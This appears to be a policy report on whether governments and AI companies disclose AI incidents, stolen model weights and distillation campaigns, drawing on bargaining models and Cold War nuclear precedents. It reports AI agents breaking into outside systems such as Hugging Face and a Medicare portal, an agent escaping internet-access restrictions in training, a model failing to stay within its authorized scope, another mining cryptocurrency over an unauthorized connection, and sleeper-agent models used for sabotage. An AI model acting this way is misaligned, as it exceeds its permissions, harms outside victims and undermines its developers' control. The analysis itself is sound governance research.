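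In the EU, the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines, such as two days for disrupted infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights. Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the reports. OpenAI never intended to release the internal prototype behind most of the Hugging Face break-in, and it is less clear whether these duties apply to models like that.

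These laws explain little of what companies told the public in 2026, since even a mandatory report would have been confidential. Companies may still have disclosed incidents to avoid stricter rules or prosecution. Australia considered whether OpenAI had committed a crime and is weighing its own mandatory reporting.

### Strong models, weak controls

Unlike the accident in the bargaining example, none of the incidents in the table disabled a military system or any other national capability. If anything, the break-ins showed that American models were better at hacking than outsiders had realized. A Chinese official reading OpenAI's report would have learned that the company had trouble controlling its agents, but would have had little reason to think the United States was militarily weaker.

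OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and legislators were deciding how strictly to regulate it. This gave the company an incentive to misrepresent how well it controlled its models, and the silence about the wiki is consistent with that. But the company would be misleading investors, customers and regulators rather than a military rival.

These incidents were also harder to keep secret than most accidents a state might want to hide, because they had outside victims. Hugging Face could publish what it found in its own records, and anyone could see the wiki's edits. No outsider would have had such evidence if a fault had spoiled a training run or degraded a military targeting system. The table probably leaves out the incidents that developers hid best.

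A break-in that became public on 24 November is closer to a weakness of the state. Attackers entered an unclassified system that the CIA and other American intelligence agencies used to study public information. The contents were not secret, but analysts' searches could reveal what the agencies were interested in, according to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About*. Investigators have not publicly identified the attackers, who knew about the weakness before the public did.

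### Setbacks that OpenAI made public

OpenAI's pauses in training are better evidence about hidden weakness, because a rival could have learned from them that the company was losing time. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all work on the model that had driven the Hugging Face break-in. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also said its largest planned training run was on hold, and restarted that run ten days later.

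OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. The company said it would stop all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with software tools. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to its best model. Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' summary of that report.

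American companies and officials were describing AI as a race with China at the time. In the extension of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, a leader has reason to hide an accident that shrinks its lead. But OpenAI announced most of its pauses, which counts against the idea that rivalry is enough to keep American developers silent about setbacks.

This is weaker evidence of how governments would behave. OpenAI chose to pause and could resume, and its existing models still worked. It may have expected the delay to be too short for a rival to exploit. The announcements could also help the company by reassuring regulators and supporting its chief executive's call for the whole industry to slow down. If the armed forces had been running the project, their usual secrecy rules would probably have covered the pauses.

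### Would China bury an AI disaster?

In the Foreign Affairs article *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*, Drexel and Kelley (2023) argue that an AI disaster is especially likely in China, partly because its political system tends to cover up disasters, which makes it harder to learn from them. If this is right, Chinese developers and officials would hide AI accidents whether or not the government was bargaining with the United States.

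China's history provides some support. The Banqiao dam collapsed in 1975 and killed tens of thousands of people, but the government kept the death toll secret for about 30 years. In 2003 officials understated the number of SARS cases in Beijing until a military surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, told journalists. In both cases officials most obviously kept the facts from Chinese citizens, so fear of blame at home explains the secrecy better than rivalry does.

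There is also evidence of openness in China. After Jiang spoke out, the government dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor and began to report more openly. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities within hours, although the rule does not require anyone to tell the public. Researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba also voluntarily disclosed, in a technical paper, that an AI agent called ROME had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer during training and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency.

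No Chinese developer is known to have announced a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. Chinese developers may have concealed one or failed to notice it, or their agents may have been less capable. The better China is at concealing such incidents, the weaker the silence is as evidence that none occurred. Suppose there was an even chance that a Chinese laboratory had had one. Silence lowers that chance to 33 percent if half of all incidents become public, but only to 47 percent if one in ten does.

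American companies also kept quiet for weeks or months in 2026, and researchers and journalists revealed the wiki and Google cases. The clearest difference between the United States and China may therefore be how freely outsiders can investigate and publish. China's censors could suppress a report by a Chinese victim, but they would have much less power over a foreign company that found a Chinese agent in its systems.

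## When a rival steals an AI model

A government that hides an accident hopes its rival will never learn of it, but a rival that has copied an AI model's weights already knows about the theft, and probably knew before the owner did. In the notation of the accident example, q, the rival's estimate of the chance that the other side is weakened, is therefore 1. The rival makes its larger demand whatever the victim announces, so the victim gains nothing by hiding the loss from the thief.

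Each side can still have private information. The thief may not know whether the victim has noticed the theft, how it found out or what it could prove to others. The victim may not know how well the thief can run the copy.

### Pretending not to have noticed

A version of the accident example shows how much the victim might gain by staying silent. Each side starts with an even chance of winning, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose the stolen model raises the thief's chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.65. A victim that knows this expects 0.35 − 0.1 = 0.25 from war, so it accepts any demand up to 0.75. A victim that has not noticed the theft still thinks the odds are even, so it refuses any demand above 0.6.

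A thief that thinks its theft has gone unnoticed therefore can't demand everything its new strength would justify. If it demands 0.75, it expects the victim to fight, and war is worth only 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 to it. It does better to demand 0.6, which leaves the victim with 0.4. A victim that has noticed the theft can keep that 0.4 by pretending not to know.

The pretence stops working if the thief becomes suspicious enough. Let s be the thief's estimate of the chance that the victim has noticed. Demanding 0.75 is worth 0.75s + 0.55(1 − s) = 0.55 + 0.2s to the thief, which is more than 0.6 when s is above 0.25.

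Pretending not to know about the theft is also dangerous if the stolen model is very powerful. Suppose the model raises the thief's chance of winning a war to 0.75. War is then worth 0.65 to the thief, but an unsuspecting victim would concede only 0.6, so the thief would rather attack than settle. The two sides could avoid war if the victim revealed what it knew, because an informed victim would accept any demand up to 0.85. If the thief made a take-it-or-leave-it demand, the victim would still get only 0.15, the same as it would get from war. The victim would gain from speaking up if the two sides shared the benefit of avoiding war.

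### What a thief can do with the copy

A thief needs a lot of computing power to use stolen weights on a large scale. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve analysis that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 percent and China's at 14 percent. A Chinese agency that stole a model could probably run it for a few important tasks, such as searching for software flaws, but might struggle to provide it to all of China's armed forces. American officials would have to guess how widely the agency had deployed it.

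The thief also has to trust what it has stolen. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* recounts that two spies separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the American plutonium bomb. The second copy reassured Soviet leaders that the first was not FBI disinformation. This mattered because the people running the Soviet project had reason to think they would be executed if the first test failed.

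A stolen AI model is easier to check because the thief can run it, but tests may not reveal everything. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that appear harmless during testing and misbehave later. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* describes such models as a way for China to sabotage American systems. An owner that expected a theft could use the same trick by leaving a doctored model for the thief to find.

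The Cipher Brief also warns that Chinese hackers could learn more about a company's unreleased models than American national security officials know. If so, the company might discover a theft without its government realizing what the country had lost. The thief would then have a more accurate view of the American position than the government, which would overestimate it as the uninformed leaders do in Davis's model.

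### Whether the thief shows its gain

To get better terms from a stolen model, the thief has to convince the victim that its gain is real. But the victim may then respond, for example by fixing the software flaws the model could find. Suppose this would cut the thief's chance of winning from 0.65 to 0.55. The table shows what the thief gets from a settlement and from war.

| Thief's choice | Settlement | War |
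|---|---|---|
| Hide the gain | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Show it, and the victim can respond | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Show it, and the victim cannot respond | 0.75 | 0.55 |

If the victim can respond, the thief should show its gain only when it thinks the chance of war is below one third. If the victim cannot respond, the thief should show its gain unless war is certain. Green and Long found the same trade-off in decisions about secret weapons. A thief in a close technology race has another reason to hide its gain, because a leader that learns its lead has shrunk may speed up.

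Stalin hid both his theft of American atomic secrets and the bomb he built with them. On 24 July 1945, at the Potsdam conference, President Truman told him that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but did not say that it was an atomic bomb. Stalin showed so little interest that Truman thought he had missed the point, although Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years. Stalin's muted response protected the spies and kept him from looking intimidated while the two governments bargained over Germany and Eastern Europe.

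According to notes from the KGB's archives, one of those spies, the physicist Ted Hall, had explained that he wanted to ensure the Soviet Union would not arrive at a peace conference "in the position of a power subjected to blackmail".

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, a copy of the American plutonium design, on 29 August 1949 and did not announce it. An American aircraft soon collected radioactive particles from the explosion. On 23 September Truman announced that the United States had evidence of an atomic explosion in the Soviet Union, but did not say what the evidence was. TASS, the Soviet news agency, hid the test by replying that people might have heard blasting for construction work. It also exaggerated how long the country had known how to build a bomb, claiming that it had possessed the secret of the atomic weapon since 1947.

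Moscow had reason to fear a response because it had hardly any bombs yet. Four months after his announcement, Truman ordered work on the much more powerful hydrogen bomb. The espionage probably saved the Soviet Union a few years at most, according to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, though even a small gain in time may have mattered.

### Four ways to respond

The victim of a theft can stay silent, protest privately to the thief or accuse it in public. If the thief believes nobody has noticed, the victim can also watch the thief's agents or feed it false material. Each response affects the thief, the victim's allies, its other rivals and, if a company owns the model, that company's investors.

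| Response | Thief | Allies | Other rivals | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Cannot tell what the victim knows, but pays no price | Stay exposed to the stolen model, and may feel deceived later | Do not learn that the model can be stolen | Stay calm unless the news leaks |
| Private protest | Learns that the victim noticed, and may stop | Can get a confidential warning | Learn little | Learn nothing |
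| Public accusation | May face sanctions, and may retaliate | Can protect themselves and join the sanctions | Learn that a theft succeeded | Learn that the company no longer has sole possession |
| Quiet exploitation | Reveals its methods, or relies on bad material | Could act on the same false material | May steal the false material too | Learn nothing |

Publicly accusing a rival of theft can also confirm to the rival that what it stole is genuine. If Washington had announced in 1945 that spies had taken the true design of the plutonium bomb, Moscow would not have needed a second copy to confirm that the design was real.

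Britain and the United States responded to Soviet atomic espionage in several of these ways. In 1949 they identified the physicist Klaus Fuchs as a spy by decrypting Soviet cables, in a project called Venona. James Skardon of MI5, the British security service, told Fuchs that MI5 was certain he had been spying, but did not say how it knew. He also let Fuchs believe that he could keep his job if he confessed, and Fuchs confessed after several interviews. Prosecutors could then accuse him in open court in 1950 without mentioning Venona.

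Hall did not confess, and the United States never charged him, largely because the best evidence against him came from Venona, which it kept secret until 1995. Moscow had known about the project since 1949 at the latest, because Kim Philby, a British officer with access to it, was a Soviet spy. Washington therefore kept Venona secret for decades after doing so had stopped making sense as a way to deceive Moscow.

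The public trial also hurt Britain diplomatically. Britain was in talks to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States, and Fuchs's arrest helped end them. A government that has lost a secret may therefore want to hide the loss from an ally more than from the thief.

In 2015 the United States disclosed a theft of government records but chose not to formally accuse anyone. Hackers had copied records on about 22 million people from the Office of Personnel Management, including many who had applied for security clearances. The government had to warn those people, so it could not keep the breach secret. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect. But officials told the Washington Post that the administration would not publicly blame China, partly because it did not want to reveal its evidence. They also regarded the theft as ordinary espionage,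 which the United States also practises.

Chinese President Xi Jinping was due in Washington that September. Before the visit, American officials prepared sanctions over a different problem, the theft of companies' trade secrets. Xi and President Obama then agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies' commercial advantage. The agreement did not cover thefts like that of the personnel records. The summit gave American officials a reason to avoid a formal accusation, but their worries about evidence and their own government's spying might have kept them from making one anyway.

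### AI secrets taken so far

No government or AI company has publicly confirmed that a state stole the weights of a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. The known cases involve documents, conversations and attempts to get inside the companies.

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology. OpenAI told its employees and board that spring but did not tell the public, which learned of the breach from the New York Times in July 2024. According to the newspaper, executives kept quiet because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and did not inform the FBI.

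*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express, adds that the stolen details concerned GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI says the hacker reached only message channels open to the whole company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher there, had written an internal memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" and shared it with some board members after the breach.

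OpenAI's silence is poor evidence for the bargaining explanation, because there was no negotiation and its leaders didn't think a state was involved. Embarrassment could explain the silence just as well as the reasons they gave. But the silence did keep foreign intelligence services from learning that an outsider could get into OpenAI's messages, which would have been useful to them.

Prosecutors have been much more willing to publicize theft by insiders. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer from Saudi Arabia for allegedly hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. FBI director Kash Patel presented the arrest as a national security matter. But the engineer's lawyer pointed out that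 prosecutors had charged his client only with illegal recording, not with stealing trade secrets or acting as a foreign agent, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*.

In these cases, investigators found a suspect and had evidence they could use in court, so a government can present them as successes, as Russia could with the uranium thefts it acknowledged in the 1990s. A government could not do the same with a theft by an unidentified foreign hacker, or with one it knew about only from a source it wanted to protect. According to NDTV Profit's *Love, Sex Aur Dhokha*, American agencies spent about a year quietly watching a suspected Chinese agent close to the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia before the press found out, though nobody has publicly proved the allegations.

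The lack of a confirmed theft of weights is also only weak evidence that the companies' security is good. In July 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into OpenAI employees' accounts and reached the repository that holds most of the company's code. OpenAI says it does not contain model weights. In October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had got into Anthropic channels where employees discussed sensitive details of models. Both firms made their work public, which a foreign intelligence service would not do.

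The companies are taking precautions against spies. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has recruited former intelligence staff to watch for threats from its own employees. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares, it told investors that people using false identities had already applied to work there. It also warned that hackers working for states might obtain information about its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Investors can't tell from such warnings whether a theft has taken place.

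### The dispute over distillation

American companies and officials have been far more open about distillation. OpenAI and Microsoft accused DeepSeek of it soon after R1 came out in January 2025, and OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a congressional committee in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic said DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

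The Chinese companies' gains are hard to estimate. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report by a Washington think tank, cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. By another estimate, DeepSeek had used 6.4 billion tokens for the stage of R1's training in which the model learns to imitate good answers. Even a third of the extracted text would be about 8 to 21 times that amount, though CNAS describes the difference as "orders of magnitude". MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, leaving only about 3 million for the other two companies combined.

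To directly measure the effect of copying, researchers would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied answers. CNAS points out that researchers don't have the model or the data, and that the training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models is also inconclusive. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming than in abstract puzzles, but that may be because programming skill is easier to copy or because Chinese developers care more about it.

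In a memorandum on 23 April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models. The office promised to help companies defend themselves and to explore ways to hold the foreign actors accountable (Ticong, 2026, *White House Says China-Linked Actors Tried to ‘Steal American AI’*). The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 8283, that would direct the government to identify, punish and deter such campaigns.

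In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named six Chinese companies and said the Chinese government probably knew what the companies were doing. The agencies said Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help train Kimi K3, one of the most advanced Chinese models, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (2026).

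Anthropic published new accusations the same month, attributing more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). That is more than nine times the total Anthropic had reported for three companies in February, although better detection could explain part of the increase.

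### Why the victims went public

Anthropic would have hidden little from the Chinese companies by staying silent. It banned the fraudulent accounts it found, so their owners knew it had noticed. New accounts replaced the banned ones within hours.

The American companies also needed help, because a company that distills from several American models, or reaches one through several cloud services, leaves each provider with only part of the evidence. On 6 April OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, announced that they would share information about such campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But according to FDD's *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), antitrust law makes them cautious, because some of the relevant data could reveal business details or affect prices. A public case for government action could lead to clearer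 legal protection as well as sanctions.

Accusations may also have reassured investors. DeepSeek reported spending about $6 million to train a model that seemed to rival OpenAI's, which made the American companies' huge budgets look wasteful. If DeepSeek relied on answers from American models, its figure left out part of the cost, as the agencies argued in September. A company whose best model's weights were stolen cannot reassure investors by accusing the thief, because it would have to admit that a competitor might now have the same product.

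The accusers therefore had reason to exaggerate, and most of the published evidence comes from them. Distillation also happens outside China. Elon Musk acknowledged in court that his company xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output.

Publicity helps the US government justify restrictions on Chinese companies. Just Security proposes starting with export controls and adding sanctions in stages, each supported by evidence, and warns that China could retaliate by limiting exports of critical minerals. China threatened "countermeasures" in September, according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026). The US government nevertheless accused the companies openly during a trade truce, whereas in 2015 it avoided formally blaming China before a summit. One difference is that in 2026 it could name companies and say only that the Chinese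 government probably knew.

The September advisory from American officials also recommended a form of quiet exploitation, in which AI companies send suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling them and alter the answers given to confirmed ones, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). Publishing this advice warned the distillers, but it also gave them a reason to distrust every answer they collect. Checking those answers takes time and money, so the warning could be useful even if few companies follow the advice.

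### When to expect silence

The distillation dispute is a poor guide to how a government would respond to stolen weights. Distillers query the victim's service, so the victim has records it can publish without exposing a spy. A government that learned of stolen weights from an agent inside Chinese intelligence could not publish its evidence so easily. It would have good reason to stay silent while the agent was in place, or while other thieves could still get in the same way.

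A company would have its own reasons to wait before disclosing a theft, especially if it was about to sell shares. A public company has less freedom to wait, because a 2023 Securities and Exchange Commission rule gave listed companies four business days to disclose a cyberattack after deciding that it mattered to investors. The rule let the attorney general delay disclosures that would endanger national security, and stolen weights would be an obvious case for a delay.

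Silence is also likely if a foreign intelligence service takes the weights for military use. The United States would probably regard this as the kind of espionage it carries out itself, as it did with the theft of the personnel records. Both governments might then prefer to keep the dispute private, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over K-129. A duty to notify the rival would serve little purpose because the rival already knows, and proposals for notifying rivals about AI incidents leave out theft by states.

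A victim is less likely to stay silent if the thief uses the model openly or publishes its weights, or if the victim wants allies to join it in sanctions. It also has a reason to speak up, at least privately, if the stolen model is so powerful that the thief might attack while it thinks nobody has noticed the theft.

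## What the United States and China have agreed to report

Diplomats usually write notification agreements before anyone has a particular accident to hide. They decide which events each government must report and which it may keep to itself, so the wording is evidence of what rivals are willing to reveal. But it shows only what they intend, since a government may break its promise or report things it never promised to.

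### The nuclear precedents

On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Article 2 requires each side to notify the other immediately of "an accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident involving a possible detonation" of a nuclear weapon, if the incident could create a risk of nuclear war. This covers very few accidents. The loss of the Soviet submarine K-129 in 1968, with three nuclear missiles aboard, would probably not have qualified.

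Article 3 comes closer to making a state admit a weakness. Each side must report signs of interference with its missile warning systems, again only if this could create a risk of nuclear war. Such a report would tell the rival that the reporting government might not see an attack coming. The two sides presumably accepted this because a country that thinks its rival has disabled its warning systems may decide to strike first.

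The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident followed in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It applies when an accident causes, or may cause, an "international transboundary release that could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The country responsible must tell countries that may be affected what happened, when and where. The Convention covers nuclear reactors "wherever located", including those on submarines. The Soviet Union signed it a week before the fire on K-219, but it was not yet in force, so it did not oblige Moscow to warn Reagan.

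Nuclear weapons are not on the Convention's list. Under Article 3, states "may notify" others of accidents that the list leaves out. The five recognized nuclear powers, including China, declared that they would report weapons accidents too, but they did not accept a duty to do so. One reason for treating weapons differently may be that a report could reveal where a state keeps its warheads or how it moves them. The danger to neighbours doesn't explain the difference, because radioactive material can cross a border from a damaged warhead as well as from a reactor.

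### What Washington and Beijing announced

The two governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That channel ended with the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The governments agreed to hold talks again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Both were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). The break-ins by OpenAI's agents that summer gave them another danger to discuss.

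American and Chinese trade negotiators worked out the details between 20 and 23 September. The United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry said that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead the trade talks, would also set up the AI dialogue and had already held a first session (Global Times, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*).

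The White House announced on 25 September that the two countries had "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. China's State Council confirmed the agreement the next day in almost the same words, but with "AI" in place of "SI". ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The two governments promised a channel but did not commit to using it, whereas in the 1971 US-Soviet agreement the two sides "undertake to notify each other".

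It is also unclear whether the two governments have yet set up the channel, which would let either one quickly alert the other to a serious incident involving its own models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026)). Kevin Rudd, the Asia Society's global president, said he understood that it was already running, according to a report published on 5 October by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV (2026). On 10 November Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the wider dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and warned that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

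Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Brazilian magazine Veja expected the details of the incident channel within days (*O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*). Trump told reporters that minimal safeguards were a good thing, but when asked what these might be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech news site iDNES.cz (*Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). The next day Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. His remarks, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), did not mention the incident channel. The leaders plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

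### What they have not defined

By 21 November, neither government had publicly defined which incidents would trigger a message, who would send and receive it, or what companies would have to report.

American analysts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested likely triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, mentioned an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

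Triolo also said that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. As of May, US companies' cooperation with the federal government was voluntary, according to remarks quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. California requires reports, but its law did not cover the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI knew about the Medicare break-in for at least 29 days before telling Australia. If the victim had been a Chinese ministry, a hotline between the governments could have helped during those days only if OpenAI had told Washington.

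The choice of Bessent and He to lead the dialogue could also discourage candour, because they negotiate over tariffs and their governments are in dispute over American chip exports. An official who reported a damaging accident to them would be telling the people best placed to use it in a bargain. Nobody has said that incident reports would go through their offices, but having different officials handle trade talks and incident reports would remove one reason to stay silent.

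### A proposal for the channel

The most detailed public plan comes from Karson and Koh, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. They previewed it in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* in 2026, after the Beijing summit but before the September agreement. Under their plan, each government would voluntarily notify the other of urgent incidents and share only technical facts. The two sides would not use the channel to assign blame, exchange intelligence or argue about AI policy.

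The plan defines an incident as a single event in which an AI system malfunctions, behaves unexpectedly, or is compromised or misused, endangering life or property badly enough to need an urgent, large-scale response. It excludes gradual problems, such as a model whose performance slowly gets worse. It covers model weights stolen by criminals or other third parties but leaves "clearly adversarial, state-attributed incidents" to other channels.

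This definition excludes most of the weaknesses a state would want to hide. A ruined training run endangers nobody, so it does not count. A hidden flaw in a model that many military systems use would not count either until it caused an emergency. Karson and Koh want a channel that gives neither side an advantage, and a duty to report such losses would help whichever side had fewer of them.

Theft is harder to handle, because the victim may not know at first who has the stolen model. Suppose an American company finds that someone has copied its best model, and Washington warns Beijing that criminals may have it. If the thief was a Chinese intelligence agency, the agency would learn from the warning that the theft had been discovered. A careful government would therefore investigate before sending a warning, but if criminals did take the model, they could spread it around the world in the meantime.

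Karson and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel and to talk regularly between emergencies so that each side knows its counterparts. For the United States, they suggest the State Department and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests new models for the government. For China, they suggest the Foreign Ministry and the internet regulator. They acknowledge that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think the best protection against this is for both governments to fear AI accidents about equally, so that neither can treat taking part as a favour to the other.

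### Calls that went unanswered

Existing hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. According to Karson and Koh, China did not answer calls on the Beijing-Washington hotline after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999, or after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in 2001. A separate line between the defence ministries went unused during the crisis over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 and the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

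The Belgrade case is the most relevant to AI accidents. The United States said the bombing was a mistake, so it wanted to explain something that looked like an attack, which is the motive notification agreements rely on. But China did not answer the call, perhaps because its leaders wanted to show their anger or to agree on a position before talking to anyone. An incident channel could fail in the same way if one country's AI agent shut down the other's hospitals.

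The defence line is also slow, because a call requires 48 hours' notice. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, so a call requested when the attack began might not have taken place until the attack was ending.

### Why the agreements leave out hidden losses

| Arrangement | Events covered | Duty to report? | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 agreement | Possible nuclear detonations and interference with warning systems | Yes, if there is a risk of nuclear war | Other military losses |
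| 1986 Convention | Accidents whose radiation may affect another country | Yes | Nuclear weapons accidents, which are voluntary |
| US-China AI channel | "Serious incidents", so far undefined | None announced | Not yet clear |
| Proposal by Karson and Koh | Urgent dangers from malfunction, misuse or third-party theft | No | Slow failures and incidents attributed to a state |

The two nuclear agreements and the IAPS proposal cover dangers that cross borders or could start a war. None of them requires a state to report a loss that weakens only that state.

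The accident example helps to explain this. When the two sides share the benefit of peace equally, a disabled B gets 0.5 if A thinks it is intact and 0.3 if it admits the accident. Now suppose the accident also produces something that looks like an attack on A. If B says nothing, there is a chance r that A goes to war, which costs each side c. If B reports the accident, A believes it and there is no war. B does better by reporting when:

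r > 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + c)

If war does 0.1 of damage to each side, B should report only when r is above two thirds. If it does 0.6, the threshold falls to a quarter. A ruined training run looks nothing like an attack, so r is zero and B should never report it. The 1971 agreement, by contrast, deals with a war so destructive that even a small risk of misunderstanding justifies a report.

The pattern has other possible explanations. A government has little reason to ask its rival to report harmless accidents, and it could not check whether the rival complied. Radiation and cyberattacks leave evidence in other countries, so a duty to report them is easier to enforce and reveals less. These explanations do not fit the exception in the 1986 Convention well, because neighbours would want to know about a weapons accident and might be able to detect its radiation. That exception is therefore the best evidence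 in these texts that states protect military secrets even when an accident could harm others. But it does not show whether they were protecting their bargaining position or just following their usual secrecy rules.

### How the channel could widen

The nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union give some grounds for optimism. In 1971 the two countries promised advance notice only of missile launches that would go beyond their own territory towards the other. In 1987 they agreed to set up permanent centres to exchange notifications, and a year later they promised at least 24 hours' notice of every long-range ballistic missile launch. Exchanging routine messages about tests gave officials practice they would need in an emergency. But each side could already see the other's launches, so the agreements did not make either side reveal hidden weaknesses.

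An AI channel could first cover agents that break into foreign systems, and later cover faults in AI that helps detect attacks. The 1971 duty to report interference with warning systems is a precedent for this. A country whose cyber defences are reacting to false alarms might want to warn its rival before they retaliate against an innocent network. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI gives the country another reason to report the fault, because its rival might suspect it of letting a machine decide to attack.

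Fear of third parties could also encourage the two governments to report weaknesses. Bessent has said that future talks might cover uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). Russia disclosed weaknesses for a similar reason in the 1990s. But Coe and Vaynman's model suggests that the United States and China would still guard any report that exposed other military secrets.

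Some people in China are also interested. Li (2026), who directs a technology and cybersecurity institute at a Beijing think tank, proposed in the Hong Kong outlet HK01 that the two countries build a system for risk warnings and incident notification, and agree on which dangerous behaviour to forbid. Foreign Minister Wang Yi wants them to discuss rules that would apply worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Seeking worldwide rules could make Washington more cautious. Stan reported that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump said after the September summit that China was behind and therefore wanted to stop American progress, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan. If he sees requests for information as attempts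 to slow America down, he is unlikely to approve reports of American setbacks.

### What the first message would show

The first use of the channel will probably be to report that one country's agent has entered a computer system in the other. This would show that the channel works, but little about whether a country will report a weakness it could have hidden, because the victim might have found the intrusion anyway. A message sent within hours of the company's discovery, before the victim or the press had noticed, would be more informative because it would show that the sender was willing to give up a chance to stay silent.

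A report of an accident that nobody outside the country could have seen would be much stronger evidence against the pattern of hiding weaknesses. If China told the United States that a model had escaped its developers' control inside a Chinese laboratory and that they had contained it, China would be admitting a weakness even though it had no apparent attack to explain. American officials would have to ask whether China wanted to warn them about a shared danger or to persuade them to slow down.

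If neither side sends a message, outsiders will have little way to tell whether there were no serious incidents or the governments hid them. Outsiders may not hear about messages that are sent, either. Triolo told VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information, so they may have to keep its reports secret for it to last.
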